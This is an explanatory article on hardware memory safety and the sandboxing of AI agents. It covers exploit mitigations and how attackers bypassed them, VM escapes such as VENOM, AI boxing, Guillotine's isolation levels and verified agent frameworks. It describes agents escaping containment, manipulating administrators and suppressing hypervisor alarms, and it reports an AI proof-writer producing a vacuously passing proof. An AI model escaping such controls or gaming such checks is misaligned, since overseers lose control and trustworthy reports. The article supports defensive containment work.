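# Hardware memory safety and the containment of capable AI agents

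## What is being contained, and why do memory errors matter?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that produces text and also takes actions, such as running commands, editing files, installing software and calling other services. Containment means keeping the agent from reading, changing or reaching anything outside a permitted set. The usual tool is a sandbox, a restricted environment for untrusted code, enforced by software, hardware or both. Sandboxes depend on processors, operating systems and hypervisors (software that runs virtual machines and isolates them from each other and the host). Most operating system and hypervisor code is in C or C++, where a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory that belongs to something else.

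Processor designers have built hardware that blocks some of these accesses, including Arm's pointer authentication and memory tagging, and CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International. How much this hardware helps contain an agent depends on where the memory errors are in the software the agent runs on, and on which accesses the hardware checks.

### An agent and the layers under it

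*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent receives a goal, picks a tool and its arguments, observes the result, and repeats until it judges the goal met. Each result is added to the text the model reads, so a sentence planted in a log file or web page can redirect the agent's next action, an attack known as prompt injection. The paper's threat model therefore assumes that the attacker fully controls the agent from the outset. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) makes much the same assumption for coding agents on personal computers, and adds that the design is the same whether hostile behaviour comes from injected instructions or the model's own error. On either view, safety depends on the barriers between the agent's commands and the rest of the machine.

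A coding agent that has just edited a program might run the program's tests inside a virtual machine. The model writes a command, and the agent's tools, which form the top layer, run it as a process. The process can do arithmetic on its own, but to open a file or send a network packet it must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that manages memory, files and devices for every other program. The kernel inside a virtual machine is called the guest kernel, and it can write only to a virtual disk. The hypervisor supplies that disk and confines the guest to its share of physical memory. Below the hypervisor, the host kernel writes the data to the real disk. (On Linux these two layers overlap, because part of the hypervisor usually runs inside the host kernel.) At the bottom, the processor executes the instructions of every layer and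 applies the address tables that determine which memory each program can reach.

A container is a group of ordinary processes on the host, and the host kernel restricts what they can see and use. It has fewer layers than a virtual machine because it has no guest kernel or hypervisor. gVisor is a middle option. It adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles the container's system calls, so less of the host kernel is exposed.

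Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three kinds of isolation. Code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service executes in a gVisor container on the company's servers. Claude Code, a programming agent, runs on the user's own machine inside a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, executes code in a full virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. Cowork's agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine at first, but Anthropic moved it out after finding that any start-up failure made the whole product unusable.

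Cloud and developer tools tend to use microVMs, virtual machines stripped down to start quickly. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* describes giving each user session its own microVM, which the service destroys when the session ends. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes giving each agent its own microVM, with administrator rights inside it. Docker states that the security control is the hypervisor boundary, not the separation of privileges inside the guest. Because the agent controls the whole guest, containment depends almost entirely on the layers below it.

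Many agents run without a sandbox. In Prasakis's survey of 68 users of coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in one. He recruited respondents through his own contacts, a Zurich start-up community and university forums, and treats the figure only as an informal signal.

### The trusted computing base

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes the trusted computing base as a small amount of hardware and software that security depends on, as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without harm. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards institute, explicitly includes firmware, the low-level code built into devices.

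The notes for CS 161, a computer security course at Berkeley, define a trusted component as one that can violate the security goals if it misbehaves. The term is misleading because it doesn't imply that the component is reliable. A trustworthy component is one that people have good reason to expect to work, and a large kernel can easily be trusted without being very trustworthy.

For an agent in a plain container, the trusted computing base includes the entire host kernel. If the agent runs in a virtual machine instead, protecting the host does not require trusting the guest kernel, because an agent that takes over the guest completely would still have to get past the hypervisor. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms around Cowork's virtual machine. Two sit outside the guest kernel and would still work against an agent with full administrator control inside the virtual machine. The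 other four depend on the guest kernel, which such an agent would already control.

A defect in a shared layer is serious because isolation depends on values stored in memory. The host kernel keeps records of which process belongs to which container, which user it runs as and which pages of memory it may touch. Kernel code can write to all of these records. If a process in a container can trigger a kernel defect that alters the right record, the container no longer confines that process, however carefully it was configured. Podala Narasimha writes that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape.

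The shared layer is also large. An engineer's blog post, *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (shayon.dev), puts the Linux kernel at about 40 million lines of C. It notes that containers share the kernel's networking code, file caches and memory allocators, so one flaw in handling a malformed packet affects every container on the host. Virtual machines reduce this exposure. *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI*, from the University of Cambridge, explains that an attacker in a microVM must break through hardware-enforced virtualization to reach the host, whereas attackers have escaped from containers through kernel flaws. But hypervisors are also software and contain the same kinds of mistakes.

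### Pointers and the ninth byte

A computer's memory is a long row of bytes, each with a numbered address. A pointer is a value that holds one of these addresses, and a program uses it to find a piece of data. Watson, Moore and colleagues (2019) note in *An Introduction to CHERI* that ordinary instruction sets represent pointers as machine words, just as they do integers. The word does not record how long the data is, whether the data still exists, or whether the program obtained the address legitimately.

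Suppose a server keeps this record for each person who logs in:

```c
struct session {
    char name[8];
    char may_write;   /* 0 = no, anything else = yes */
};
```

Suppose a server stores a user's name at addresses 1000 to 1007 and a permission flag, set to 0, at address 1008. The server copies in the name that the user typed, one byte at a time, but the programmer forgot to make it check the length. An eight-letter name fits, but the last letter of a nine-letter name overwrites the flag with a nonzero value. The next time the server tests the flag, the user has permission to write. The program does not crash, and no foreign code has run. This is a data-only attack, which corrupts data a program relies on without redirecting which code it executes.

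C allows this because of how it treats arrays. When a program passes an array to a function, the function normally receives only the address of the first element, so the programmer must keep track of the length. C programs also routinely do arithmetic on pointers. The C standard classes a write beyond the end of an array as "undefined behaviour", which means that it places no requirement on what happens next, and compilers typically emit a store instruction with no check. C++ inherits the same pointers. Languages such as Java and Python check each array access while the program runs, which slows it down somewhat, and the designers of C chose to avoid that slowdown.

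The overlong name causes a spatial memory error, which is an access outside the bounds of the object that the pointer refers to. A temporal memory error, also called use-after-free, is an access to an object after its memory has been released. Suppose the user logs out and the server releases the nine bytes, but one part of the program keeps its old pointer. The memory allocator reuses those bytes for the next person who logs in. A write to `may_write` through the old pointer then changes that person's permission. A length check would not catch the error, because the address is valid and every access stays within bounds.

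*CHERI* (Watson, Chisnall and colleagues, 2024) adds a further property, referential safety, which protects pointers themselves from corruption. Pointers are stored in memory alongside other data, so if the bytes after the name had held the address of the next instruction to run, the same careless copy could have diverted the program's execution. The paper's list leaves out the use of memory that the program has not yet filled, which can leak old contents, because software already has reasonable remedies, such as setting memory to zero before use.

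In the example, the name and the flag belong to one record, which the program obtained as one block. A hardware check that guards only whole blocks would let the ninth byte through, because address 1008 is inside the block. Watson and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 article that arrays inside a record sometimes need narrower bounds. They warn that these are harder to adopt, because much C code deliberately works backwards from a pointer to one field to find the record around it.

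### From bug to exploit, and two kinds of protection

The missing length check is a bug, a mistake in the program. It would be only a bug if the server copied names solely from a fixed list of short ones. Once an outsider can supply the name, it is also a vulnerability, a defect that an attacker could use to break a security rule. The nine-letter name that switches the flag is an exploit, which is input or code that uses the defect to gain control the attacker should not have.

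Real exploits often need to chain several such steps, for instance a leak that reveals where data lies followed by a write that changes it. But Watson, Baldwin and colleagues (2025) observe in *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* that one faulty line among millions can be enough for an attacker to take total control of a system.

A deterministic protection blocks every invalid access of a given kind, while a probabilistic one blocks each with a known chance, because it relies on a secret that an attacker might guess. If the secret is eight bits long, a blind guess has a 1 in 256 chance of succeeding. If the system draws a fresh secret after each failure and lets the attacker continue, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (255/256)^*k*, which passes one half at the 178th attempt. The protection is therefore much more useful if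 an operator investigates the first crash than if the server restarts automatically after each one. If another defect leaks the secret, the attacker needs only one attempt.

A deterministic defence can still be incomplete. Many systems enforce a rule that a page of memory can be writable or executable but never both. The rule reliably stops an attacker from writing new instructions into a data page and running them, but it does not stop a program from writing past the end of a buffer. The 2025 report by Watson and colleagues lists narrow coverage of attacks and dependence on secrets that attackers can leak or guess as separate reasons why defences fail over the long run.

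### Speculative execution

Some leaks occur even though the program as written makes no invalid memory access. When a processor reaches a test such as "is the length at most eight?", it may have to wait for the length to arrive from memory. To save time, it uses speculative execution: it predicts the answer, runs the following instructions early, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. The discarded work can still leave traces in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker who times later memory accesses can infer from those traces what the discarded instructions read. The best-known attacks of this kind, disclosed in 2018, are called Spectre. They matter for containment because virtual machines on the same computer share the processor. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) notes that even microVMs need complex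 countermeasures against such leaks, in both the host and the guest.

### The promise of memory safety in hardware

Hardware protection acts while the program runs and does not fix the mistake in the source code. If the processor in the nine-letter name example enforces an eight-byte limit on the name field, the first eight stores succeed. The ninth raises a hardware exception, the operating system normally ends the process, and the flag stays 0. The attacker gains no permission, but the server's other users lose their connections.

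Watson and colleagues concede in their 2024 article that whether such a crash counts as a fix depends on the threat. For containment, it is usually the better outcome. Lampson and colleagues call a system "fail-secure" if the failure of an untrusted part can make it wrongly deny access but never wrongly grant it, and a stopped kernel also errs toward denying access. The crash keeps the agent contained, though it may also stop every sandbox on the machine.

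Hardware memory safety means that the processor blocks a program's memory accesses when they break rules it can check, even if the software is wrong. A deterministic check blocks every such access, while a probabilistic check blocks each one with a known probability.

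## How far do arguments for AI containment depend on the machine underneath?

Computer scientists studied how to contain untrusted programs long before anyone expected such a program to be an AI. Their arguments and the later ones about AI all depend on some part of the machine working correctly, but they differ in which part that is and how much scrutiny it receives.

### The confinement problem

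Butler Lampson gave the question its standard form in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), nineteen years before he and his colleagues described the trusted computing base. He describes a customer who gives private data to a service, a program that someone else owns. The service needs the data to do its job but might pass it to its owner. Lampson calls preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

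The service could leak the data in obvious ways, by writing it to a file that the service's owner collects later or by sending the owner a message. Less obviously, it could encode a few bits in the bill, or vary how heavily it uses the computer so that another program can read the pattern by watching how fast the system runs. Lampson calls this last path a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for carrying information.

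The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. Lampson dismisses this as impractical, because useful programs have to ask the operating system (he calls it the supervisor) for files, memory and processor time. He instead proposes that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, that program must be confined too. The supervisor cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it to find and block every channel, for instance by slowing the service down until its use of the machine matches what the customer specified. Lampson concedes that there is probably no rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Where blocking a channel would take too many resources, he suggests limiting how much data it can carry.

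Lampson treats ordinary access control as largely solved. He opens by stating that designers already know well enough how to run an untrusted program in a controlled environment, and one of the two papers he cites for this is about hardware protection rings, which the processor uses to separate code by privilege level. The problem he studies assumes that access control works. A memory error in the supervisor breaks that assumption, because a service that can overwrite the supervisor's records can give itself access without needing a covert channel.

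### Boxing an AI

Writers on AI risk later took up the problem as "boxing", which means keeping a very capable AI in a closed environment. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examine an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions. They conclude that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. They recommend physical methods of control in every case but do not consider them sufficient. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, defines an AI version of the confinement problem and proposes a protocol for a more secure environment, which might delay harm while people benefit from the system. His proposals include limits on how much the AI can communicate and a category of "safe questions", meant to stop it from tricking an operator into doing something dangerous.

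Oracle designs and communication protocols both restrict the conversation between the AI and people. Neither helps much if the AI can reach the network through a defect in the operating system, so both assume that the machine is secure. This assumption is easier to justify for an oracle, which only has to produce text, than for a coding agent, which constantly makes system calls that run the kernel code where defects occur.

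Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2016) looked more closely at the machine in *The AGI Containment Problem*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly human ability at most mental tasks. A prudent team would test such a system thoroughly before using it, but the tests could be dangerous. The paper identifies weak points including memory corruption, graphics processors, flaws in virtual machines, and RowHammer, an effect in which repeated access to one row of a memory chip flips bits in neighbouring rows. Memory-safe hardware directly addresses memory corruption and those virtual machine flaws that are memory errors. It does not address RowHammer, because the program never makes an invalid access to the bits that change.

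A year later the same authors, in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), searched a public database of vulnerabilities for common virtualization and sandboxing products. Every major product they checked had critical vulnerabilities that people had discovered within the previous two years. They thought developers could probably fix every flaw that is easy enough for a human to find, but saw no reason to expect the products to withstand an attacker smarter than humans. They also considered air gaps, which physically disconnect a machine from the internet but do not protect the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware itself from tampering.

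The proposed remedy is to combine several dissimilar containment tools, so that a vulnerability in one does not compromise the whole system. How much this helps depends on what the tools share. Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of defeating each of two tools. The chance of defeating both is one in a hundred if they fail independently, but it stays close to one in ten if both run on the same kernel and a kernel defect is the most likely way through either.

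Babcock and colleagues see containment as a way to test an AI while researchers give it more robust safety properties, not as a long-term solution. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, also reports doubts about long-term confinement and warns that an AI on physically isolated hardware might still manipulate components to create covert channels. Companies now run agents in sandboxes as everyday products, which is harder for the same kinds of software than containing an AI during a time-limited, closely supervised test.

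### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes hardware and software built specifically to contain a malicious AI, but reports no prototype. The design confines the model's own computation. An ordinary agent sandbox usually confines the commands that an agent issues, while the model that produces them runs on other servers.

On an ordinary processor, a hypervisor and its guests can run on the same cores, which lets data leak through shared caches, as in the Spectre attacks. Guillotine therefore gives the hypervisor its own cores and memory, and the model's cores are not wired to that memory. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, inspect and change its contents, and switch it off, but a model core can do none of these things to a hypervisor core.

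Mickens and colleagues separate the hypervisor's cores from the model's for two main reasons. They worry that a malicious model would study its sandbox to find a way out, so they want to hide the details from it. They also want the hypervisor to be able to examine everything the model computes. The hypervisor cores can fix the model's memory settings so that the model cannot create new executable pages or change old ones, which is meant to stop it from improving itself by rewriting its own code. Separate cores also simplify part of the processor, since the model cores no longer need a special hypervisor mode or the extra address tables that normally keep guests out of the hypervisor's memory.

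Having no wires between the model's cores and the hypervisor's own memory is a stronger barrier than a bounds check, because no pointer on a model core, however corrupted, can refer to that memory. But the model still has to use networks, disks and graphics processors. To use them, it writes each request into memory that it shares with the hypervisor and then interrupts a hypervisor core, which examines the request and carries it out if it is reasonable.

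The code that reads those requests handles data written by a possible attacker. If it copied a request without checking the length, it would have the same defect as the server that copied a nine-letter name into an eight-byte field. Mickens and colleagues want the hypervisor to be small and to come with a formal proof that rules out buffer overflows and similar errors. Memory-safe hardware in the hypervisor cores would be another way to protect this code.

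The design has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| Standard | It uses its normal inputs and outputs, under the hypervisor's control |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts its inputs or outputs, or records more of its activity |
| Severed | It loses all inputs and outputs but stays powered, so that the hypervisor can examine it |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and the system disconnects network and power cables reversibly |
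| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so people must replace them before the model can run again |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or other physical means destroy the cores and supporting equipment |

The last three levels are there in case the isolation in software and silicon fails. Mickens and colleagues compare them to the fail-safes of nuclear power plants. At least five of the seven administrators must agree to relax the level, but three can tighten it. A model that manipulated four administrators therefore could not loosen its own confinement, and the other three could still shut it down. The hypervisor software can tighten the level by itself but cannot relax it. It also exchanges regular signals with the administrators' console, and the system goes offline if the signals stop.

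Disconnecting the power cable works regardless of what is in the hypervisor's memory, but the decision to disconnect it may depend on that memory, because the component that detects misbehaviour is part of the hypervisor software. A model that corrupted this software without crashing it might be able to suppress the alarm and keep the regular signals going. Administrators would then need some other reason to act. Physical fail-safes therefore limit the damage from a memory error in the hypervisor only if somebody notices the error or its effects.

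Guillotine's aim also differs from that of existing security levels for AI models. Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, defined five such levels in a 2024 report on the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to Mickens and colleagues' summary, the weights stay on servers and off personal devices from level two upward. At levels four and five, the model runs in a confidential computing environment, where hardware shields a computation from other software on the same machine. This protects the model from attackers outside the environment. Containing an agent requires protecting what is outside from the agent, and a machine can provide either protection without the other.

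### Containment Verification

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) deals with the agent framework, the ordinary software at the top of the stack that turns a model's output into actions. Moon and Varshney wanted a guarantee that would hold whatever the model's training or intentions, so they made no assumptions about how the model chooses. Their proof treats the model as a procedure with no contents that may return any action of the permitted type, including the worst one. Researchers in program verification call this technique "havoc".

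They applied it to PocketFlow, a very small framework, with an interface that offers the model four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. If the model requests a file outside the folder, the framework must deny access.

The proof compares two descriptions of the framework. An abstract model describes how a safe framework behaves, and a concrete model describes how this framework operates. Moon and Varshney have to establish four things:

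- The abstract model obeys the policy under every possible sequence of actions.
- The two models start in matching states.
- For every step the concrete model can take, the abstract model can take a matching step under the same action, and the two end in matching states again.
- Whenever a step of the abstract model obeys the policy, so does the matching step of the concrete model.

The theorem then follows by induction. The two models start in matching states and every step keeps them matched, so every run of the concrete model corresponds to a safe run of the abstract model. Every effect that the concrete model produces therefore complies with the policy, whatever actions the AI chooses and in whatever order. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, checks the proof and compiles the verified program into Python.

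This is a theorem about a description of the framework. For it to apply to a running agent, several other things must be true, and Moon and Varshney say so plainly:

- The policy captures what its authors intended.
- Every outside effect available to the agent passes through the modelled actions.
- The rules for matching states and events between the two models are right.
- Dafny's verifier and compiler work correctly, and so does the small piece of code that passes the model's choices to the verified program.
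- The Python runtime, operating system and processor behave as expected. The proof does not cover concurrency, timing, side channels or hardware faults.

Memory errors come under the last item. Suppose a defect in the Python runtime let the agent change the stored name of the permitted folder. The verified check would run exactly as proved but compare each request with the wrong folder. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a privilege-escalation flaw that lay in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade, as an example of the risk in layers that people audit but do not verify. They recommend a sandbox underneath the verified framework.

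The guarantee also weakens as the permitted actions become broader. A policy can describe the effect of an action that reads one file, but an action that runs any shell command can do almost anything the operating system allows. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that the guarantee is then only as strong as the limits on that action. Coding agents usually need a shell or something close to it, so their containment depends mostly on the kernel and the hypervisor.

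AI models wrote the specifications and proofs in this project. Moon and Varshney made four runs on two example agents, and Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. The runs also showed that a proof can succeed without protecting anything. The policy template had no field for some of the second agent's actions, and when the AI writing the proof could see the agent's code, it left the nearest available field empty. A rule about every item in a list is automatically true if the list is empty, so Dafny accepted the proof, and three automatic quality checks missed the problem.

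### The dispute over provable safety

Some researchers hope to base much more of AI safety on mathematical proof. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who developed the idea with the physicist Max Tegmark, argues that proof is the right tool against an opponent who may be more intelligent than the defenders. Testing covers only the attacks that somebody tried, whereas even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible. No general procedure can verify every program, which is a common objection to this approach, but Omohundro answers that engineers do not need one because they can design their systems to be easy to verify. He also expects AI to make proofs fast and cheap to produce.

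Andrew Dickson, a critic of this programme, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that their conclusions hold in the world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. His example is the spacecraft that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to look for design errors in its landing computer, but their proofs did not cover the landing as a whole and could not rule out a short circuit or a defective transistor in the computer.

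The disagreement is narrower for containment than for AI safety in general. Dickson's most persuasive cases involve harms such as dangerous DNA sequences, where a proof would need an accurate model of the human body. Omohundro has said that he focuses on securing infrastructure, including software without security holes and hardware that does not leak signals. Existing methods can prove claims about digital systems that people designed, such as the claim that a certain hypervisor never writes outside the bounds of an object, though Dickson's point about the transistor still applies to these claims.

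Another long-standing reason for doubt was that specialists needed a great deal of time to write proofs by hand. Moon and Varshney's results suggest that AI is removing this obstacle, at least for small programs. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, broadly favours using AI to build verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. He thinks developers who offered verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

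A proof about one software component normally assumes that no other code writes to that component's memory. In a large C program, this is true only if none of the other code has a memory error that would let it do so. A memory-safe processor that confines each component to its own memory can enforce the assumption even when other components have bugs. The proof then relies on the processor and the software that sets up the boundaries, instead of on every other part of the program.

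### The argument as premises

The argument that a sandbox contains an agent has six premises. Memory-safe hardware can support two of them, one directly and one in part.

1. The policy permits only what its authors want the agent to be able to do. (No hardware support.)
2. Every path from the agent to anything outside the sandbox passes through a component that enforces the policy. (Partial support.)
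3. Those components decide each request as the policy requires. (No hardware support.)
4. The agent cannot use a memory error to change the code or data of those components, or to read their secrets. (Direct support.)
5. The processor, memory chips and devices work as their designers specified, and do not leak information through timing or other physical effects. (No support. The hardware protection itself depends on this premise.)
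6. The agent cannot persuade the people in charge of the sandbox to loosen it. (No hardware support.)

Therefore, the agent cannot read, change or reach anything outside the permitted set.

The second premise is only partly supported, because only some paths run through memory. Hardware can prevent a compartment, a part of a program with access only to certain memory, from accessing any other memory, but it cannot detect that an operator has left open a network connection that the policy should have forbidden.

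How strongly a check supports the fourth premise depends on whether it is deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic check rules out every access of the kind it covers. A probabilistic check makes each attack attempt unlikely to succeed, which is a weaker assurance against an agent that can try many times. The premise also has to hold for every component that enforces the policy, which for an agent in a plain container includes the whole host kernel.

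If the fourth premise fails, the first three can fail too. A mistake in the policy exposes only what that part of the policy covers, but an agent that can overwrite the host kernel's memory may be able to escape even a policy with no mistakes.

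## What does the history of exploits show about hardware defences?

Attackers have exploited memory errors since at least 1988, when the Morris worm spread through a buffer overflow. Designers of processors and operating systems responded with a series of defences, and attackers found a way around each one. These defences blocked particular ways of using an invalid memory access but left the access itself possible, so their failure does not by itself show that newer hardware will fail too.

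### The share of vulnerabilities that are memory errors

Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) reports that memory errors made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year and entered in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. A companion post, *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019), adds that this proportion had hardly changed in over a decade, despite better tools and guidance for developers. Matt Miller (2020), a Microsoft security engineer, collected figures for other companies' products, ranging from about 60% of severe bugs in Chrome to about 90% of vulnerabilities in Android. One of his slides shows a memory error that he introduced into the Windows kernel himself in 2016.

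*Memory safety*, published by Chromium, the project behind Chrome, reports that around 70% of 912 serious bugs since 2015 were memory errors. Half of those errors were use-after-free bugs. Browser makers have sandboxed untrusted code for much longer than AI companies have, so their experience is relevant to agents. Chromium's engineers designed the browser assuming that these bugs exist, and write that isolating websites from one another was only just enough to stay ahead of attackers. The smallest unit they can isolate is a process, and processes use too many resources to give every task its own. Some large C++ components therefore still handle data from many websites at once. Google's *An update on memory safety in Chrome* (2021) also warns that sandboxing, site isolation and automated bug-finding are reaching their limits.

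These figures are out of date, at least for Android. In 2025, memory errors fell below 20% of its vulnerabilities for the first time (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*). Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Vander Stoep, who works at Google, attributes the decline to the company's use of Rust for new code, not to hardware. Rust is a programming language whose rules prevent most memory errors.

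The layers that confine an agent have changed less. Android first enabled Rust support in its 6.12 kernel, which also brought its first production Rust driver. Rebert (2026), in *Memory Safety at Scale*, expects operating systems to keep relying on some C and C++ code even if AI makes large-scale rewriting practical. Memory errors can also remain numerous when they are a small share of all vulnerabilities. Android's November 2026 updates fixed over 200 vulnerabilities (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). If a fifth of those were memory errors, there would be about 40 in that month alone, though the monthly updates and the yearly counts may not cover the same components.

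### VENOM

A virtual machine needs devices such as disks and network cards. On many systems, a host program called QEMU imitates them, so whatever the virtual machine sends to a device becomes input for a C program running outside it. In *VENOM*, Geffner (2015) announced a flaw in the code that imitates a floppy disk drive. He warned that an attacker inside a virtual machine might be able to escape to the host and, from there, reach every other virtual machine on it.

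The defect was a buffer overflow, a spatial memory error. It was roughly a decade old, according to SC Media's *'VENOM' vulnerability enables virtual machine escapes*. The code was still present although hardly anyone used floppy disks any more. eWeek's *VENOM Driver Flaw Puts Cloud Services, Virtualized Servers at Risk* lists the KVM and Xen hypervisors and standalone QEMU as affected, but not VMware's or Microsoft's hypervisors. Geffner's employer, the security company CrowdStrike, worked with the main vendors and cloud providers to fix the flaw by the day of the announcement, according to its *VENOM Vulnerability Details*.

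The guest sent data to QEMU, a trusted program, which then made the invalid write. The processor's address tables had not failed, so stronger separation between guest and host memory would not have helped. A processor that enforced the buffer's bounds inside QEMU would have stopped the write, and the attacker would probably have crashed only their own virtual machine.

Taking over QEMU also did not necessarily give an attacker control of the host. Ubuntu's *VENOM* (2015) explains that its standard setup ran QEMU under a separate user account and confined it with AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do. On such a system, an attacker would probably have needed a second flaw, for example in the host kernel, to reach the rest of the host.

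### Non-executable memory and the reuse of existing code

In 2013, Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), divided a typical takeover into six steps:

1. A pointer becomes invalid, because it goes out of bounds or outlives its object.
2. The program reads or writes through that pointer.
3. The access corrupts a code pointer, a stored address that tells the program which code to run next.
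4. The corrupted pointer holds the address of code that suits the attacker.
5. The program jumps to that address.
6. The code there runs.

Early exploits placed the attacker's own instructions in a data buffer and made the program jump to them. Non-executable memory blocks this at step 6, because the processor refuses to run instructions from pages marked as data. Together with read-only code pages, it enforces the rule that no page is both writable and executable. The processor checks page permissions anyway, so the rule adds almost no overhead. The protection is incomplete in browsers and other programs that generate machine code as they run, because they must write the code before executing it.

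Code reuse was the remaining class of attack. An attacker can redirect a program to one of its existing functions, or chain together many short fragments of its code, a technique known as return-oriented programming. Large code bases such as the standard C library usually contain enough fragments to carry out any computation. Szekeres and colleagues conclude that no policy can stop such an attack at the final step, because the instructions are a valid part of the program.

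### Address randomisation and information leaks

An attacker has to know where code is to reuse it. Address space layout randomisation places a program's code and data at different addresses each time it starts, so an exploit that relies on a fixed address will usually crash the program. This probabilistic protection acts on step 4.

Early versions of address randomisation were weak. A 32-bit machine had so few possible positions that an attacker could find the right one by repeated guessing. In 2013, most Linux distributions still left the main program at a fixed address, because making it movable slowed it by about 10% on average. A 64-bit machine has far more positions, but one leaked address can make guessing unnecessary. The remaining class of attack was therefore the information leak, in which a memory error reveals a value the program should have kept secret.

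Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that defeated both non-executable memory and randomisation, each by leaking an address and then reusing code. In five of the six, the target was running a script supplied by the attacker, which could read the leaked address and immediately build the rest of the attack. Leaks were harder to use against remote servers, where the attacker had to get the information back over the network. A coding agent is more like the attacker who supplies a script, because it runs its own programs on the machine that confines it and can act immediately on their output. It would therefore probably gain more from a leak than a remote attacker would.

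Researchers responded by shuffling code more finely, down to individual instructions. *SoK*, a 2026 survey by Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, points out that it took over a decade to show that randomising code cannot stop code-reuse attacks by itself. Programs have to store code addresses in ordinary data, and an attacker who can read that data can find them. Some later designs replaced the addresses with opaque identifiers, but attackers could copy and reuse the identifiers.

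Stack cookies also depend on a secret. The compiler adds code that places a random value between a function's local buffers and its return address, where the program continues after the function ends. The code checks this value before the function returns. The check detects a continuous overflow towards the return address because the overflow changes the cookie, but it misses a write that lands directly on the return address.

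### Control-flow protection and data-only attacks

Control-flow integrity acts on step 5. When a program is about to jump to an address stored in memory, this defence checks that the address is one the original code could legitimately jump to. A shadow stack similarly checks return addresses against a protected second copy. Intel processors support versions of both. Arm's pointer authentication also protects code pointers, using authentication codes generated with a secret key, but the PACMAN attack later showed how to guess these codes without causing a crash.

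These checks removed many code-reuse techniques, especially those that jump into the middle of functions. How many remain depends on how precise the checks are. If the rule allows a jump to the start of any function, an attacker can still call whole functions in a harmful order. Jacobs and colleagues also describe a failure in programs that mix languages. If C code with control-flow checks works alongside Rust code without them, a memory error in the C code can corrupt a code pointer that the Rust code later uses, and neither the C code's checks nor Rust's memory safety catches it.

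Even a perfect control-flow check does not stop data-only attacks, such as the one in which a ninth letter switched on a user's permission to write. The program follows a path that its source code allows, but chooses that path using a corrupted value. Data-only attacks were possible before control-flow integrity was introduced. Szekeres and colleagues discussed them in 2013, noting that they are also called "non-control-data attacks". They became more important as designers made it harder to redirect the code.

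At first, researchers saw data-only attacks mainly as a way to change a few valuable items, such as a user's identity or a configuration setting. Hu and colleagues later showed that attackers could make real programs carry out arbitrary computations by repeatedly corrupting their data, a method they named data-oriented programming.

Data-only attacks are a particular concern for containment because the host kernel stores access permissions as data. The processor cannot identify which variables matter, since that depends on their meaning in the program. Szekeres and colleagues therefore argue that stopping corruption at this stage requires protecting every variable. A narrower alternative, KENALI, identifies critical data in the Linux kernel and isolates it. Jacobs and colleagues find that KENALI stops data-only attacks if, as it assumes, other defences already prevent control-flow hijacking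 and leaks.

### What the record supports

Defences have made exploits harder to develop and reduced the number of bugs that attackers can use. When a system has both non-executable memory and randomisation, attackers often can't use an overflow unless they can also leak memory addresses. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026) counted 90 zero-days of all types in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor publicly releases a fix. Google also noted that many of the exploits against mobile devices chained three or more flaws to achieve a single goal.

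Miller reported in 2020 that most vulnerabilities in Microsoft's systems software were not known to have been exploited, that widespread exploitation had become uncommon, and that many attackers had turned to easier methods such as phishing. He credits exploit mitigations, sandboxes and other controls together, so his data do not show how much any one hardware feature contributed.

Public exploits are also a selected sample, so nobody can work out from them how often a given defence fails. *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks* (Tarre, 2026) notes that Google's totals reflect only what it has tracked and may change as past incidents come to light. Attackers with a working exploit have good reason to keep it secret. Attackers who abandon a bug because a defence made it useless rarely announce that either, and researchers can publish a successful bypass more easily than a failed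 one, so the public record leaves out both failures and successes of the defences. *Google GTIG* (Paganini, 2026) reports that exploitation of browsers fell to historic lows in 2025, which could mean that browsers are harder to attack, that other targets are easier, or that defenders are missing more attacks.

### Must every defence fail?

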